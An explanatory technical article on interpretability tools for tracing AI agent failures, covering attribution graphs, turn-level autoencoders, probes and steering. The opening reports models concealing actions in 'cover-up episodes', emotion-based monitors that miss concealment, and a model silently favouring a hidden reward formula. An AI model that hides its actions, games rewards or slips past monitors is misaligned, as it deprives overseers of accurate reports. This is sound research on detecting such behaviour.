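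A probe can also measure something that only correlates with the cause. In Anthropic's experiments, steering Mythos Preview towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while steering it towards frustration or paranoia made them less common. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that these emotion directions may stand in for the model's representation of its situation, such as having a clear path forward or running out of options. If so, a monitor based on emotions would work only when the emotion and the situation occur together. It would also miss anything in the activations perpendicular to its directions, because that part adds nothing to the dot product.

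Anthropic reports features but not emotion scores for the two cover-up episodes, so Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on the same transcripts. If the emotion scores stayed flat while the concealment features were strongly active, emotion-based monitoring would miss the concealment.

Steering can test a cause without a full graph, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with an edited explanation. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation at one token, used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while adding a random direction had less effect. This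 is decent evidence that the representation of the reward influenced the answer, but the original behaviour is fragile and doesn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public API.

The engineer in the invented episode could try an even simpler approach if the explanations at call 140 suggested that the model represented the user as having approved the deletions. The engineer could add a sentence to the prompt stating that the user has not approved any, generate fifty new plans, and compare them with fifty from the original prompt. If the new plans left the settings file alone much more often, the engineer would have a useful fix and might reasonably stop there. This wouldn't prove the explanation correct, because a reminder might help whatever the cause. To find out what in the original prompt led the model to include the file in the deletions, the engineer would still have to trace the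 prompt's influence.

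## Attribution over whole turns and sentences

A single suspect call can still be too long for an attribution graph. An average prompt in the invented episode has about a million active features, and real agents' prompts can be several times longer. An engineer can shrink the graph by treating each message or sentence as one unit. This shows roughly which parts of the prompt influenced the output, so the engineer can then examine individual tokens in only those parts.

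### Features for a whole turn

A *turn* is one message in a conversation, such as the user's request, an answer from the model or the result of a tool. Der and colleagues average the model's activations over all the tokens in a turn:

x̄ = (1/|T|) · Σ xₜ, summed over the tokens t in turn T

Here xₜ is the residual stream at token t, and |T| is the number of tokens in the turn. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these averages with the usual loss:

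L = ‖x̄ − dec(enc(x̄))‖²

The encoder, enc, converts the average into feature activations and keeps about 128 of them. The decoder, dec, rebuilds the average from those features, and L is the squared error. An average contains as many numbers as one token's activations, so the standard training code works unchanged. With Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, one pass through the training data took about 1.5 hours on four H100 chips.

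Averaging over a turn favours features for things that persist through it, such as its topic or tone, because signals that vary from token to token mostly cancel out. In one example, the model claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it (the answer is 88). The strongest turn-averaged features included one for wrong answers to this kind of puzzle, while the strongest per-token features were about digits and arithmetic, and none were about mistakes.

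### One node per feature, turn and layer

Der and colleagues trained these autoencoders at four of the model's layers and connected their features in a graph. Each node is one feature in one turn at one layer. The edge from a feature A to a later feature B has the weight

W(A→B) = (1/|T_A|) · Σ α(A,t) · (d_A · gₜ), summed over the tokens t in A's turn

where

- |T_A| is the number of tokens in A's turn.
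- α(A,t) is A's activation at token t. With turn-averaged features it is the same at every token in the turn.
- d_A is A's direction in the activations, scaled to length 1.
- gₜ is the gradient, which measures how much a small change at token t would raise B.

B also belongs to a whole turn, so the gradient is an average over that turn:

gₜ = (1/|T_B|) · Σ (∂hₛ/∂hₜ)ᵀ d_B, summed over the tokens s in B's turn

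Here hₜ is the residual stream at token t in A's layer, hₛ is the residual stream at token s in B's layer, and d_B is B's direction. The derivative ∂hₛ/∂hₜ measures how a small change in hₜ affects hₛ.

Suppose a "clean-up plan" feature has an activation of 3 in a turn of four tokens, and d_A · gₜ is 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0.1 at those tokens. The average is 0.1, so the edge weight is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. This is only an estimate, because the formula treats the combined effect of the several layers between autoencoders as linear.

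If the 10,000-token prompt consists of 40 turns, the saving is large:

| | One node per token | One node per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate nodes (4 layers, 128 features) | 5.12 million | 20,480 |
| Pairs of nodes | 13 trillion | 210 million |
| Storage at 4 bytes per pair | 52 terabytes | 0.8 gigabytes |

The number of nodes falls by a factor of 250, the average number of tokens in a turn, and the number of pairs falls by the square of that. The model still processes all 10,000 tokens, and each backward pass still covers the whole prompt, but the software runs far fewer backward passes because it needs only one per target node.

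Dividing by |T_A| makes each edge an average effect per token. If a 20-token instruction and a 2,000-token directory listing have edges of equal weight, the listing's total effect is a hundred times larger. Averaging helps short instructions stand out in an agent's prompt, but it means the edge weights don't rank parts of the prompt by total influence.

### Good descriptions, poor identification

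Der and colleagues measured *coverage*, or how completely a list of features describes a turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a summary of each turn and chose the better of two lists. The turn-averaged list won an average of 87.9% of these comparisons against four alternatives, though two of the alternatives were weak, which raises the average. It won 79.7% against the strongest alternative, which ranked per-token features by their highest activation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which presents the work as preliminary, reports 77% for turn-averaged against per-token features.

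The result depends heavily on how the researchers prompt the judge. When they wrote the start of Sonnet's answer for it, a common way to control the format, the average win rate dropped to 49.1%, about chance. With Haiku 4.5, a smaller judge, the win rate was 82.7% with this technique and 62.7% without it. Turn-averaged features also scored highest on a numerical measure of similarity between the features and the summary, though only by a small margin. They probably do describe turns more completely, but it's hard to say by how much.

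Per-token features are better for *discrimination*, which means picking the right turn from ten candidates using only the list of features. The judge succeeded 95.0% of the time with per-token features and 73.9% with turn-averaged ones. An agent's prompt could easily contain ten similar directory listings, and a turn-averaged feature might show that they are all lists of files but not which one includes the settings file.

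The method may also work less well on tool results because the training data were ordinary chats. An autoencoder trained only on the assistant's turns had 1.5 to 3 times as much error on the user's turns. Training on both removed most of the extra error, so a team using the method on agents should probably train on tool results as well. Length seems to matter less. The features still gave sensible descriptions of two documents of 27,000 and 30,000 tokens, about 150 times longer than the average training example, though the researchers chose both documents by hand.

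### Testing the turn-level graphs

Der and colleagues gave Qwen a system prompt of 12 paragraphs, each with a different instruction, and treated each paragraph as a separate turn. They asked eight questions, each intended to make one paragraph relevant, and measured that paragraph's share of the system prompt's influence on the output. The share was higher than with a neutral request in all eight cases, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points.

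For a multiplication question, for example, the share for the paragraph about showing mathematical working rose from 6.2% to 7.0%. That is still below the 8.3% each of the 12 paragraphs would get in an equal split, so an engineer who picked the paragraph with the largest share would have picked the wrong one. The comparison with a neutral request is more useful, but the published results give the change only for the intended paragraph, and another paragraph may have risen more. Per-token features gave almost the same shifts, so averaging didn't lose much here.

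In the second case, a 14-turn chat, the model first refused a request, then complied, and then began repeating itself. The standard pruning method reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. This was still too much to read, so the researchers followed the strongest edges back from the output by hand. They found a chain from a feature for repetitive text to one for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), then to features for nuclear weapons and AI safety disclaimers in earlier turns.

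With per-token features, the same search led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON". The turn-averaged path makes much more sense, but the researchers chose both the conversation and the path, and a plausible path may still be wrong. They don't report testing whether switching off the jailbreak feature stopped the repetition.

They did test individual edges on a larger scale. In 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, they took the 40 strongest edges from each graph, added a vector of length 1 along the source feature's direction at every token in its turn, and measured the change in the target. Repeating this for three types of autoencoder gave 36,000 interventions. In every graph, at least 95% of the changes were in the predicted direction. The size of the change matched the edge weight less well, and turn-averaged features did worst of the three types.

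The agreement also fell as the conversations got longer. A 40-turn prompt is well outside the tested range, so I'd be cautious about trusting the weights there. The test is quite lenient, because adding a small vector and measuring the result is nearly a direct measurement of the gradient in the formula. It shows that the linear estimate works for small changes, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing a feature entirely.

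Two further scores measure how much of the computation a graph explains. *Completeness* is the share of the influence entering the graph's nodes that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by how much each node matters to the output. *Replacement* is the share of paths from the prompt to the output that pass only through features. Turn-averaged graphs scored lowest on both at every conversation length, so although they may be the easiest to read, they leave the most unexplained. Both scores rose as conversations got longer, and Der and colleagues don't yet know why.

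### When one token matters

Averaging can remove exactly the detail that an engineer is looking for. If a signal has strength s at m of a turn's n tokens and is absent from the rest, its strength in the average is

s · m/n

Averaging over a 250-token turn shrinks a signal of strength 50 at one token to 0.2. The autoencoder keeps only about 128 features, so a signal that weak will probably disappear. An instruction to keep the settings file might take up 12 of those 250 tokens and retain about 5% of its strength. Averaging also gives every token equal weight, although Der and colleagues cite research showing that models sometimes store a summary of a sentence at its full stop.

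*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two tests of giving averaged activations to a verbaliser, the tool that puts activations into words. In the first, the model had a secret word, which the verbaliser's explanations mentioned mostly at the start of the model's turn. Averaging over more tokens made the word steadily harder to recover. In the second, the model had made something up, and the explanations were about equally likely to mention this at any point in the made-up passage. Averaging over more tokens helped until the average extended beyond the passage, then started to hurt.

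The best length therefore depends on how much text the signal covers, which an engineer usually won't know in advance. One solution is to try several lengths, as *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) does by training autoencoders on averages over chunks of different sizes. The engineer in the invented episode could also split each long tool result into paragraphs, as Der and colleagues did with the system prompt.

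Another option is a *nested* autoencoder, which learns features for turns and tokens together. Der and colleagues divided its 32,768 features into two halves. The first half has to reconstruct the turn's average, while the full set has to reconstruct every token:

L = Σ ‖dec(enc(xₜ)) − xₜ‖² + λ · ‖dec₁(enc₁(x̄)) − x̄‖²

The first term adds up the errors on individual tokens. In the second term, the subscript 1 means using only the first half of the features, and λ sets the weight of the average. The researchers settled on λ = 1.

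The table gives the error of each type as a fraction of the activations' squared size, so an autoencoder that always returned zero would score 1.

| Autoencoder | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The nested version was nearly as accurate as each specialist on its own task and had the highest completeness and replacement scores. But its lists of features described turns poorly, winning at most 31.5% of the coverage comparisons. An engineer might do best to read the turn-averaged features and use the nested ones for tracing, though this requires training both.

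### Circuits for single sentences

A model's reasoning can fill thousands of tokens in one turn, so a sentence is often a better unit of attribution than the whole turn. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) built an attribution graph for each step in the reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained a classifier on graph statistics to find wrong steps, much as He and colleagues later did for lines of code. Its AUROC was 92% on synthetic arithmetic, against 76% for the best alternative, and 70% on school maths problems, against 63%. A classifier trained on the arithmetic scored only 57% on the school problems.

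In one case, the model evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) multiplied before finishing the addition. Zhao and colleagues switched off a multiplication feature at that point, and the model then got the right answer. They consider the method too computationally demanding to be a practical checker.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, cut the cost by tracing only a few tokens in each sentence. Their aim is to detect *unfaithful* reasoning, which doesn't reflect how the model actually reached its answer. The selection starts with each token's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was when it wrote the token:

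H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, summed over every possible token j

where pⱼ is the probability of token j. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, while a 99% to 1% choice has only 0.06. After discarding the tokens with the lowest entropy, they replace each remaining token with an alternative and let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence. This gives a necessity score:

N = λ · D_sentence + (1 − λ) · D_next

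D_sentence is the change in the sentence's meaning, D_next is the change in what the model predicts will follow, and λ (unrelated to the one above) balances the two. The token's final importance is

I = N · (1 + βH)

with N and H rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and β setting how much uncertainty counts. They keep a few of the most important tokens, trace back from the last of them, and include only features at the selected tokens.

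A small neural network compresses each sentence's circuit into a list of numbers, which becomes a node in a graph of the whole reasoning. A second graph is built from the average activations of each sentence. A large difference between the two graphs counts as evidence that the reasoning is unfaithful. The system is trained on human-labeled examples.

Its accuracy was between 69% and 78% on four sets of questions, 3.3 to 11.5 percentage points above the best alternative on each. The paper claims a gain of 5.4 points on the mathematics set, but its table gives 3.3. Both parts of the token selection seem to help, since average accuracy fell from 75.5% to 65.5% with entropy alone and to 69% with the replacement test alone.

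It traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens than the method of Zhao and colleagues and used about half as much memory. The older method ran out of memory on two of the four sets, even on a chip with 80 gigabytes. The improvement is useful, but it was measured on question-answering tasks, and halving the memory wouldn't be nearly enough for a full graph of a 10,000-token prompt.

The edges in the sentence graph connect each sentence to the next one and to later sentences with similar representations. They don't measure influence, so the graph can't show that the third sentence led to the eighth. The final output is one score for the whole piece of reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) measures influence between sentences by averaging the token-to-token scores for each pair, but it doesn't identify the features involved.

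The token selection may be the most useful part for an engineer studying call 312. The engineer could replace tokens in the model's reasoning and check whether the model still issues the delete command, which could help them choose which output token to trace.

### From a turn back to its tokens

The engineer could use a turn graph to choose which turns to search for features when building a full attribution graph. Suppose the turn graph for call 312 shows that three of the 40 turns account for most of the influence on the delete command. At 250 tokens each, they contain 750 tokens and about 75,000 active features. Storing the edges among those features takes about 11 gigabytes, compared with 2 terabytes for the whole prompt. The greedy method, which is limited to 8,192 features, could then include 11% of the candidates instead of 0.8%.

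The model has to read the full prompt, because deleting the other 37 turns would change the activations everywhere after them. The software should then leave those turns' features out of the graph. Grouping everything from those turns into one node would help the engineer see how much influence the graph omits.

The two graphs normally use different sets of features, because one set comes from autoencoders on averages and the other from transcoders on single tokens. The engineer can therefore carry over the choice of turns but not the features. A nested autoencoder might solve this, because the same feature can appear at both levels.

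Der and colleagues don't test this combination, and nobody else appears to have published a test. Shen and colleagues come closest by restricting a circuit to selected tokens, but they choose the tokens within one sentence and don't start from a graph of turns. On prompts short enough for a full graph, a fairly simple test would be to build both graphs and count how many of the full graph's most influential features lie in the turns that the turn graph selected.

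I expect the turn graph to do worst on instructions the model ignored. If the instruction to keep the file had almost no effect on call 312, its turn will rank low, even though the engineer wants to know why it had no effect. The engineer should add that turn to the full graph whatever its rank.

### One prompt at a time

A turn graph covers many turns, but only those in the prompt of a single call. The graph for call 312 can show that the plan influenced the delete command, but not why the model wrote the plan at call 140. The activations on the plan's text may also differ between the two calls because the rest of the prompt has changed.

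*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) shows how much a single backward trace can miss in long conversations. The method starts from a phrase in the model's answer, scores the earlier sentences (usually by the attention from the phrase to each one) and selects the top three turns, then repeats the process from each of those turns. If a turn is a tool result, the method goes to the message that requested it. It stops when it reaches the user's words or the system prompt.

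In customer-service conversations, one pass with either of two attention-based scorers found an average of 18% of the original sources, while repeated passes found 87%. The single pass tended to stop at a recent message that already contained the information. Repeating the search also raised the share from 40% to 77% when the score measured only textual similarity, so much of the gain comes from the repetition itself.

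These figures measure agreement with answers, mostly written by language models, about where information came from. They don't show which features or circuits carried it. The method also assumes that the model could read the whole earlier conversation at each turn. In the invented episode it couldn't, so after tracing the delete command to the plan, the engineer has to load the logged prompt of call 140 and build a new graph from it.

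## Testing a circuit inside the chosen call

The earlier stages leave an engineer with one call, a few turns in its prompt that seem to matter, and a rough idea of where in the output the decision falls. The engineer then looks for the features behind that decision and checks that changing them changes the output. Three studies from 2026 try to explain agents' decisions in roughly this way. One found a direction in the activations that switches tool calls on and off. Another correctly identified, about three quarters of the time, which of three memory operations had failed, and the third ended without an explanation.

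### The procedure for call 312

Suppose call 312 consists of a few hundred tokens of reasoning followed by the command `rm settings_old.ini`. The numbers for this call are again invented.

The engineer has to choose a target token before building a graph. This can be the first token of the file's name in the command, unless the model had already named the file in its reasoning. In that case, the name in the command is little more than a copy, and a graph would lead back to the reasoning. To find where the model settled on the deletion, the engineer can cut the logged output at several points and have the model continue fifty times from each. If 55% of the continuations from the start of the reasoning delete the file, and 96% do so once the model has written "I'll clear out the remaining old files", the model probably settled on the deletion in that sentence. If the rate instead stays low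 until the command, as we'll assume here, the file's name is the right target.

The engineer also needs a contrast prompt, one nearly identical to the original on which the model does something else. A graph for a single prompt includes features that would be active whatever the model deleted, such as those for shell commands. Comparing the two prompts removes most of these features. The prompts should differ as little as possible and have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other.

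| Change to the prompt of call 312 | Probability of the file's name |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| In the plan, replace the file's name with another old file's name | 7% |
| In the user's instruction, change "keep" to "remove" | 94% |

The engineer has learned from three forward passes, without a graph, that the plan is clearly responsible and the instruction has almost no effect. But a probability of 92% has little room to rise, so the last edit is worth repeating with the file already off the plan, where the instruction might matter more.

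The engineer then builds the graph for the difference in score between the file's name and the name the model prefers under the edited plan. This graph covers only the turns selected using the turn graph and the turn with the user's instruction. After pruning, the engineer groups the remaining features and labels the groups. The result might be a path from a group labeled "listed for removal" on the plan's text to one labeled "say settings" at the end of the prompt.

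To test this path, the engineer ablates its features and compares the effect with that of ablating random ones:

gap = |Δp(named features)| − |Δp(random features)|

where Δp is the average change in the target token's probability. If removing ten named features lowers the probability from 92% to 31%, and removing ten random ones lowers it to 89%, the gap is 0.61 − 0.03 = 0.58. The random features should come from the same layers and token positions. They should also be about as active as the named ones, because removing a weak feature rarely does much.

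A large gap shows that the features matter, but their labels could still be wrong. The group labelled "listed for removal" should become inactive when the engineer takes the file off the plan, and stay active when the engineer replaces that file with a different one. If the group stays active in both cases, it probably represents something else.

Two more checks take little extra work. The engineer can run the ablation once with the attention patterns fixed and once with the model free to recompute them. If the results differ a lot, part of the effect runs through changes in the attention patterns, which the graph leaves out. The engineer should also let the model finish the command with the features removed, because it may still delete the file another way, such as with `rm *_old.*`, or write nonsense.

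### One verb that decides a tool call

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* shows how useful a good contrast can be by examining why a model calls a tool on some requests and replies in text on others. The experiments mainly used Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched off. When this model calls a tool, the first token it writes is a special marker, so the whole decision is expressed in one known token.

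An agent's prompt contains role instructions, tool descriptions, a template for formatting tool calls and the user's request, any of which might affect whether the model calls a tool. In coding tasks, the researchers found they could often flip this decision by changing a single verb. The model calls the tool when asked to *write* a function but answers in text when asked to *discuss* the same function. The researchers kept 500 pairs of prompts in which the verb had this effect, using 300 to find the mechanism and 200 to test it.

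They then used *activation patching*, which means copying activations from one run into another. They ran the model on a "discuss" prompt but replaced the activations at one layer and one token position with those from the matching "write" prompt. This changed the decision at the verb's position in early layers and at the prompt's last position in later layers. At layer 24, patching the last position alone produced a tool call on every held-out prompt.

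The average difference between the two sets of activations at that point is a direction they call the tool-call vector:

μ = mean of [h(write) − h(discuss)]

where h is the residual stream at layer 24 and the last prompt position. When they added μ to the "discuss" prompts, tool calls went from 0% to 100%, and when they subtracted it from the "write" prompts, calls fell from 100% to 0%. The change in the marker's score was about the same size as the natural difference between the two kinds of prompt.

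That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had selected the pairs for a clean flip. The tests on other material are more informative:

| Test on Qwen3-8B | Calls started by adding μ | Calls stopped by subtracting μ |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, database queries and email (300 pairs) | 100% | 100% |
| Customer-service episodes from τ²-Bench | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| Requests with no instruction verb | not reported | 93.1% |

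The researchers rescaled the vector to suit each task for the first row and used it unchanged for the other two rows. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of the decisions on τ²-Bench.

The τ²-Bench row is the most relevant to the staged search. Its prompts contain 5,385 to 15,690 tokens, about the size of the prompt at call 312, and include 16 to 43 tools and a history of earlier calls. A vector from short coding prompts still had a clear effect on these prompts, but it stopped only about a third of the tool calls. Something else in the long prompts must also have been pushing the model towards tools, or the tool-calling signal must have been too strong for the vector to cancel.

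The researchers also looked at where the decision to call the tool comes from. On neutral requests, the model called the tool with an average probability of 85%, and an analysis verb such as "discuss" lowered this to 0.4%. Removing the format template from the prompt nearly eliminated tool calls. When the template was the only scaffolding around the request, the model almost always called the tool, whichever verb the request used. Using a transcoder, the researchers found that analysis verbs activate features for "no tool needed", which counteract this default, while verbs such as "write" have little effect on it. They report the same mechanism in seven models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families.

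So the model tends to call a tool unless something suppresses the call. This would complicate the diagnosis of an unwanted call, because a graph of that call alone may show only the template and the task. The suppressing features would be missing from the graph because they were inactive. To find them, an engineer would also need a matching prompt on which the model doesn't call the tool.

The vector controls whether the model calls a tool, but not which tool it calls or what arguments it gives. At call 312, subtracting a similar vector might well stop the deletion, but it would also stop the agent from listing files or running tests.

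### Circuits for writing, managing and reading memory

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* builds attribution graphs for calls with more varied outputs. Many agents store facts between conversations. In the *write* operation, the model extracts facts from a conversation. In *manage*, it compares each new fact with similar stored ones and chooses to add, update, delete or do nothing. In *read*, it answers a question using facts the software has retrieved. A mistake in any of these operations can be hard to notice. In one example, the smallest model in the study received a fact unrelated to a stored memory, chose "update", and overwrote the memory.

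The researchers traced all three operations in four Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The prompts followed mem0, an open-source memory system, and the conversations came from LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions. To settle which token to examine, the researchers wrote the start of the answer themselves. For the manage operation, for example, they began the answer with the name of a field, so the model's next token was the decision.

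For each operation and model size, the researchers built 200 graphs, using only runs that a larger model had judged correct. Each graph started with the 4,096 most influential features. The researchers counted which features recurred across the graphs instead of reading each graph individually. They used 70% of the graphs to find the recurring features and the other 30% to test them. In the test, they ablated the ten most common features and compared the effect with that of ablating random active features from the same layers and position.

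| Model size | Write gap | Manage gap | Read gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| 4 billion | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| 8 billion | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| 14 billion | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

A gap of 0.697 means that removing the ten features changed the probability of the model's chosen token by about 70 percentage points more than removing random ones did. All the gaps are clearly above zero except those for write and read at the smallest size. The comparison favors the circuit a bit, because the random features matched the circuit's features in layer and position but not in strength, so many of them were probably weak.

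The researchers conclude that small models can route memories before they have detectable circuits for extracting or using the content. The pattern also appeared in two sizes of Gemma 3, which makes it more convincing. But the 0.6-billion-parameter model still got the correct fact into the store 54% of the time, and the researchers traced only correct runs, so something in that model must be extracting facts. The ten most common features don't capture it, perhaps because the computation involves many more features or runs through attention. Similarly, if an ablation at call 312 shows no gap, the graph may be missing the mechanism.

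Larger models have a milder version of this problem. At 14 billion parameters, the manage gap is only 0.048, which the researchers attribute to the computation spreading over more features. The gaps also depend on the transcoder. Using a different one on the same Gemma model lowered the write gap from 0.29 to 0.20, so small differences in the table probably don't mean much.

### What the write and read circuits share

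In the 8-billion-parameter model, the write and read circuits share a cluster of about ten features near layer 34 of 36. To learn what the cluster does, the researchers copied its activations from one read prompt into a second, unrelated one. This changed the model's top choice in 110 of 200 cases, while copying other features from the same layers changed none. The model never switched to the first prompt's answer, so the cluster doesn't seem to hold the answer.

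They next tested prompts in which the memory contradicted what the model already knew. One asked for the capital of France while the memory contained a wrong answer. They took the average difference in the cluster's activations between prompts with and without a memory, and steered the model along that direction. In the 14-billion-parameter model, steering one way cut the odds of the memory's answer, relative to the model's own, by about 35%, and steering the other way raised them by about 35%. The 8-billion-parameter model was easier to steer away from the memory's answer (odds down 41%) than toward it (odds up about 11%).

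An engineer working on call 312 would want a similar direction for how much the model relies on the plan rather than the user's instruction. The experiment suggests that such directions can exist, but it also shows that they can depend on how the information is presented. When the researchers gave the same facts as ordinary context instead of memories, a direction they found by the same method no longer made the model less likely to follow those facts.

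Boosting the circuits didn't make the agent much better. Multiplying the features by five in the 8-billion-parameter model raised the share of facts it stored correctly from 90.0% to 93.2%. In the 4-billion-parameter model, multiplying by five lowered the share from 83.8% to 21.8%, but multiplying by ten raised it from 83.8% to 86.6%. The researchers suggest a "resonance" at five, but that doesn't explain the drop.

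### Diagnosing 193 wrong answers

The most practical part of the study uses these circuits to identify which operation went wrong. The researchers ran the full memory system with the 8-billion-parameter model and collected 193 clearly wrong answers. For each answer, they ablated each operation's set of 30 characteristic features in turn, then blamed the operation whose features, when removed, most reduced the probability of the model's top choice. The method needs no labelled failures for training, and it identified the correct operation in 147 of the 193 cases (76.2%).

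| Method | Right operation named |
|---|---|
| Features from the circuits | 76.2% |
| Language model reading the log | 73.1% |
| Probe on the activations | 67.4% |
| Classifier trained on pipeline measurements | 63.4% |
| Operation with the most uncertain output | 51.5% |
| Always naming the most common culprit | 51.0% |
| Rules based on the answer's text | 45.4% |

The lead over the simplest methods is about 25 points, but the lead over a language model reading the log is only 3.1 points, or six cases out of 193. If the two methods disagreed on 40 cases, with one right and the other wrong each time, a lead of six would mean a split of 23 to 17. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 43% of the time, so the lead is far too small to show that looking inside the model works better than reading the log.

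The labels add more uncertainty than that. The researchers based some of them on the contents of the memory store. They attributed a failure to the write operation if the right fact never entered the store, and to the read operation if the fact was there but the answer was still wrong. For manage failures they used a language-model judge, which matched human labels on 84% of 100 cases from this benchmark. On two other benchmarks, where the judge labelled all the failures, the agreement was 82% and 79%. If 16% of all 193 labels were wrong, that would be about 31 cases, five times the lead. The true number is probably lower, because the judge didn't decide every label.

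The 51.0% reported for always guessing "read" is also hard to reconcile with the published counts. Of the 193 failures, 76 are write, 38 are manage and 79 are read, so this baseline should score 40.9%. Somebody may have left out the manage failures, since 79 of the remaining 155 is 51.0%. But no number of right answers out of 193 gives the baseline scores of 51.5%, 45.4% and 63.4% either. All four scores would fit a set of 194, so these baselines may come from a slightly different set of failures. The scores for the circuits, the log reader and the probe do fit 193. The discrepancy doesn't affect the six-case comparison, but the researchers should explain it.

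The accuracy also varies with the setup. It was 57.1% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 70.4% for the 14-billion-parameter one, and 68.3% and 72.5% on the two other benchmarks. The memory system retrieves five facts at a time by default. The researchers tried six other settings, changing this number for either the manage or the read operation, and accuracy fell to between 65% and 75% in all of them. In only one of the six did the circuits score higher than the log reader had at the default setting, which was 73.1%.

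The method assumes that the faulty operation is the one whose removal disrupts the model most. It isn't obvious why this works. If the write operation failed because its circuit did nothing, removing that circuit should make little difference. Still, the results are well above the 33% expected from random guessing, so the measurement contains information about the failure. But the feature sets come from correct runs, so the method doesn't show what went wrong inside the faulty circuit.

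A team that knows the correct answer can often check the memory store instead of tracing circuits, which is how the researchers labelled many of the cases. Circuits would be most useful when the team knows an answer is wrong but doesn't know which stored fact should have produced it. Even then, it is much easier to start with a model that reads the logs. Preparing the three sets of features for the 8-billion-parameter model took roughly 40 GPU-hours, with about 13 GPU-hours of tracing per operation.

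The prompts were also unusually easy to trace. They contained 45 to 65 tokens, compared with 10,200 in call 312, and the search had only three possible answers.

### A web agent that invents page elements

Aghzal and colleagues studied a failure in more realistic conditions, on live websites. Their agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had a list of the valid actions on each page, but in 32.6% of its 2,071 actions it named an element that didn't exist. Asked to find a used Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword". The page had no such box, but the agent could have made progress by clicking "Shop".

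To find the components responsible, they started from valid actions and changed one component at a time, multiplying the output of each MLP layer by ten and adding noise to each attention head. Most components had little effect. The changes that did cause errors produced a different kind from the agent's natural mistakes. One example was a label ending in a long row of zeros, whereas the agent's natural mistakes were sensible names for things that weren't there.

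Changing several components together worked slightly better. The best of many combinations tripled the output of every attention head at layer 22 and halved the MLP outputs at layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the bad actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. Valid actions are about twice as common as bad ones, so for every 1,000 actions, this would fix 29 and break 16.

Aghzal and colleagues next had trouble finding a contrast. They deleted a valid action from the list and ran the model again, hoping it would invent an element. It did so in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, according to their summary page, it picked another valid action. The two versions of the episode also diverged quickly. One step later, the model chose the same action in both only 28% of the time, and the two were often on quite different pages.

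Patching showed that the list of actions influenced the model's choice of the word "Search", while the task description hardly did. The largest recovery, 0.36 in probability, came from restoring the activations at layer 27, the model's last layer. Restoring that layer probably sets the output almost directly, so the result confirms that the list matters but doesn't help much to locate the computation. The researchers also couldn't tell which property of the list caused the error.

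Probes did better, and one trained on activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, reached an AUROC of 0.80. Probes at later positions in the text were stronger, but the one at the start of the element's description did well even at layer 0, the first layer. The model has already written whether it intends to click or type by that point, and the probe may be detecting little more than that choice.

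The researchers then steered the model with the weights of a probe at layer 17, which worked far better than changing components. Steering fixed 85% of the bad actions and broke 7% of the valid ones. When the action list was numbered text instead of JSON, the same steering fixed only 58% of the bad actions.

| For every 1,000 actions | Fixed | Broken | Bad actions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 326 |
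| Best set of components | 29 | 16 | 313 |
| Steering, original list format | 278 | 47 | 95 |
| Steering, numbered list | 189 | 47 | 184 |

The last row assumes that the agent makes as many mistakes with the numbered list. The 85% is the best result from 30 settings. The published percentages are consistent with a test on only 41 bad actions, of which steering fixed 35. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 72% to 93%. The effect is still large, but the researchers can't explain what in the page or the model produces it.

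Finally, they tried a pretrained sparse autoencoder. The ten features that differed most between valid and invented actions mostly promoted unrelated words. They suggest this happened because an autoencoder trained on ordinary text lacks features for what agents do. They may be right, but they analysed only layer 27, while steering had worked best at layers 17 and 18, so the test doesn't rule out useful features in the middle layers.

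### Surface errors, trajectory errors and three assumptions

Aghzal and colleagues use the case to support dividing agent failures into two types. A *surface-level* failure is a mistake in what the model writes, such as a missing bracket in a command. A *trajectory-level* failure is a mistake in what it decides to do, even though each output looks fine. In their example, a user asks for a footballer's statistics from espn.com, and the agent runs a web search and ends up on Wikipedia. The deleted settings file would also be a trajectory-level failure, since the agent made a bad decision but wrote the command for it correctly.

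They classify their own case as trajectory-level because the agent commits to a plan, such as searching, that the site doesn't support. But by their definition an error visible in the output is surface-level, and comparing the output with the list is enough to catch every invented element. They acknowledge that the boundary isn't sharp. An engineer may find it more useful to ask whether the error originated in the call under study.

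They also argue that circuit research depends on three assumptions that agents break.

*Localizability* means that a small number of components or token positions within one call are responsible for the behaviour. In a typical study of grammar, the subject of the sentence determines the verb's form, so researchers know which tokens to examine. A web agent's decision may depend on the whole list of actions, the page and the history in its prompt.

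*Stationarity* means that the runs a researcher compares stay comparable. An agent's prompt changes after every action, so a clean run and a failed run soon have little in common.

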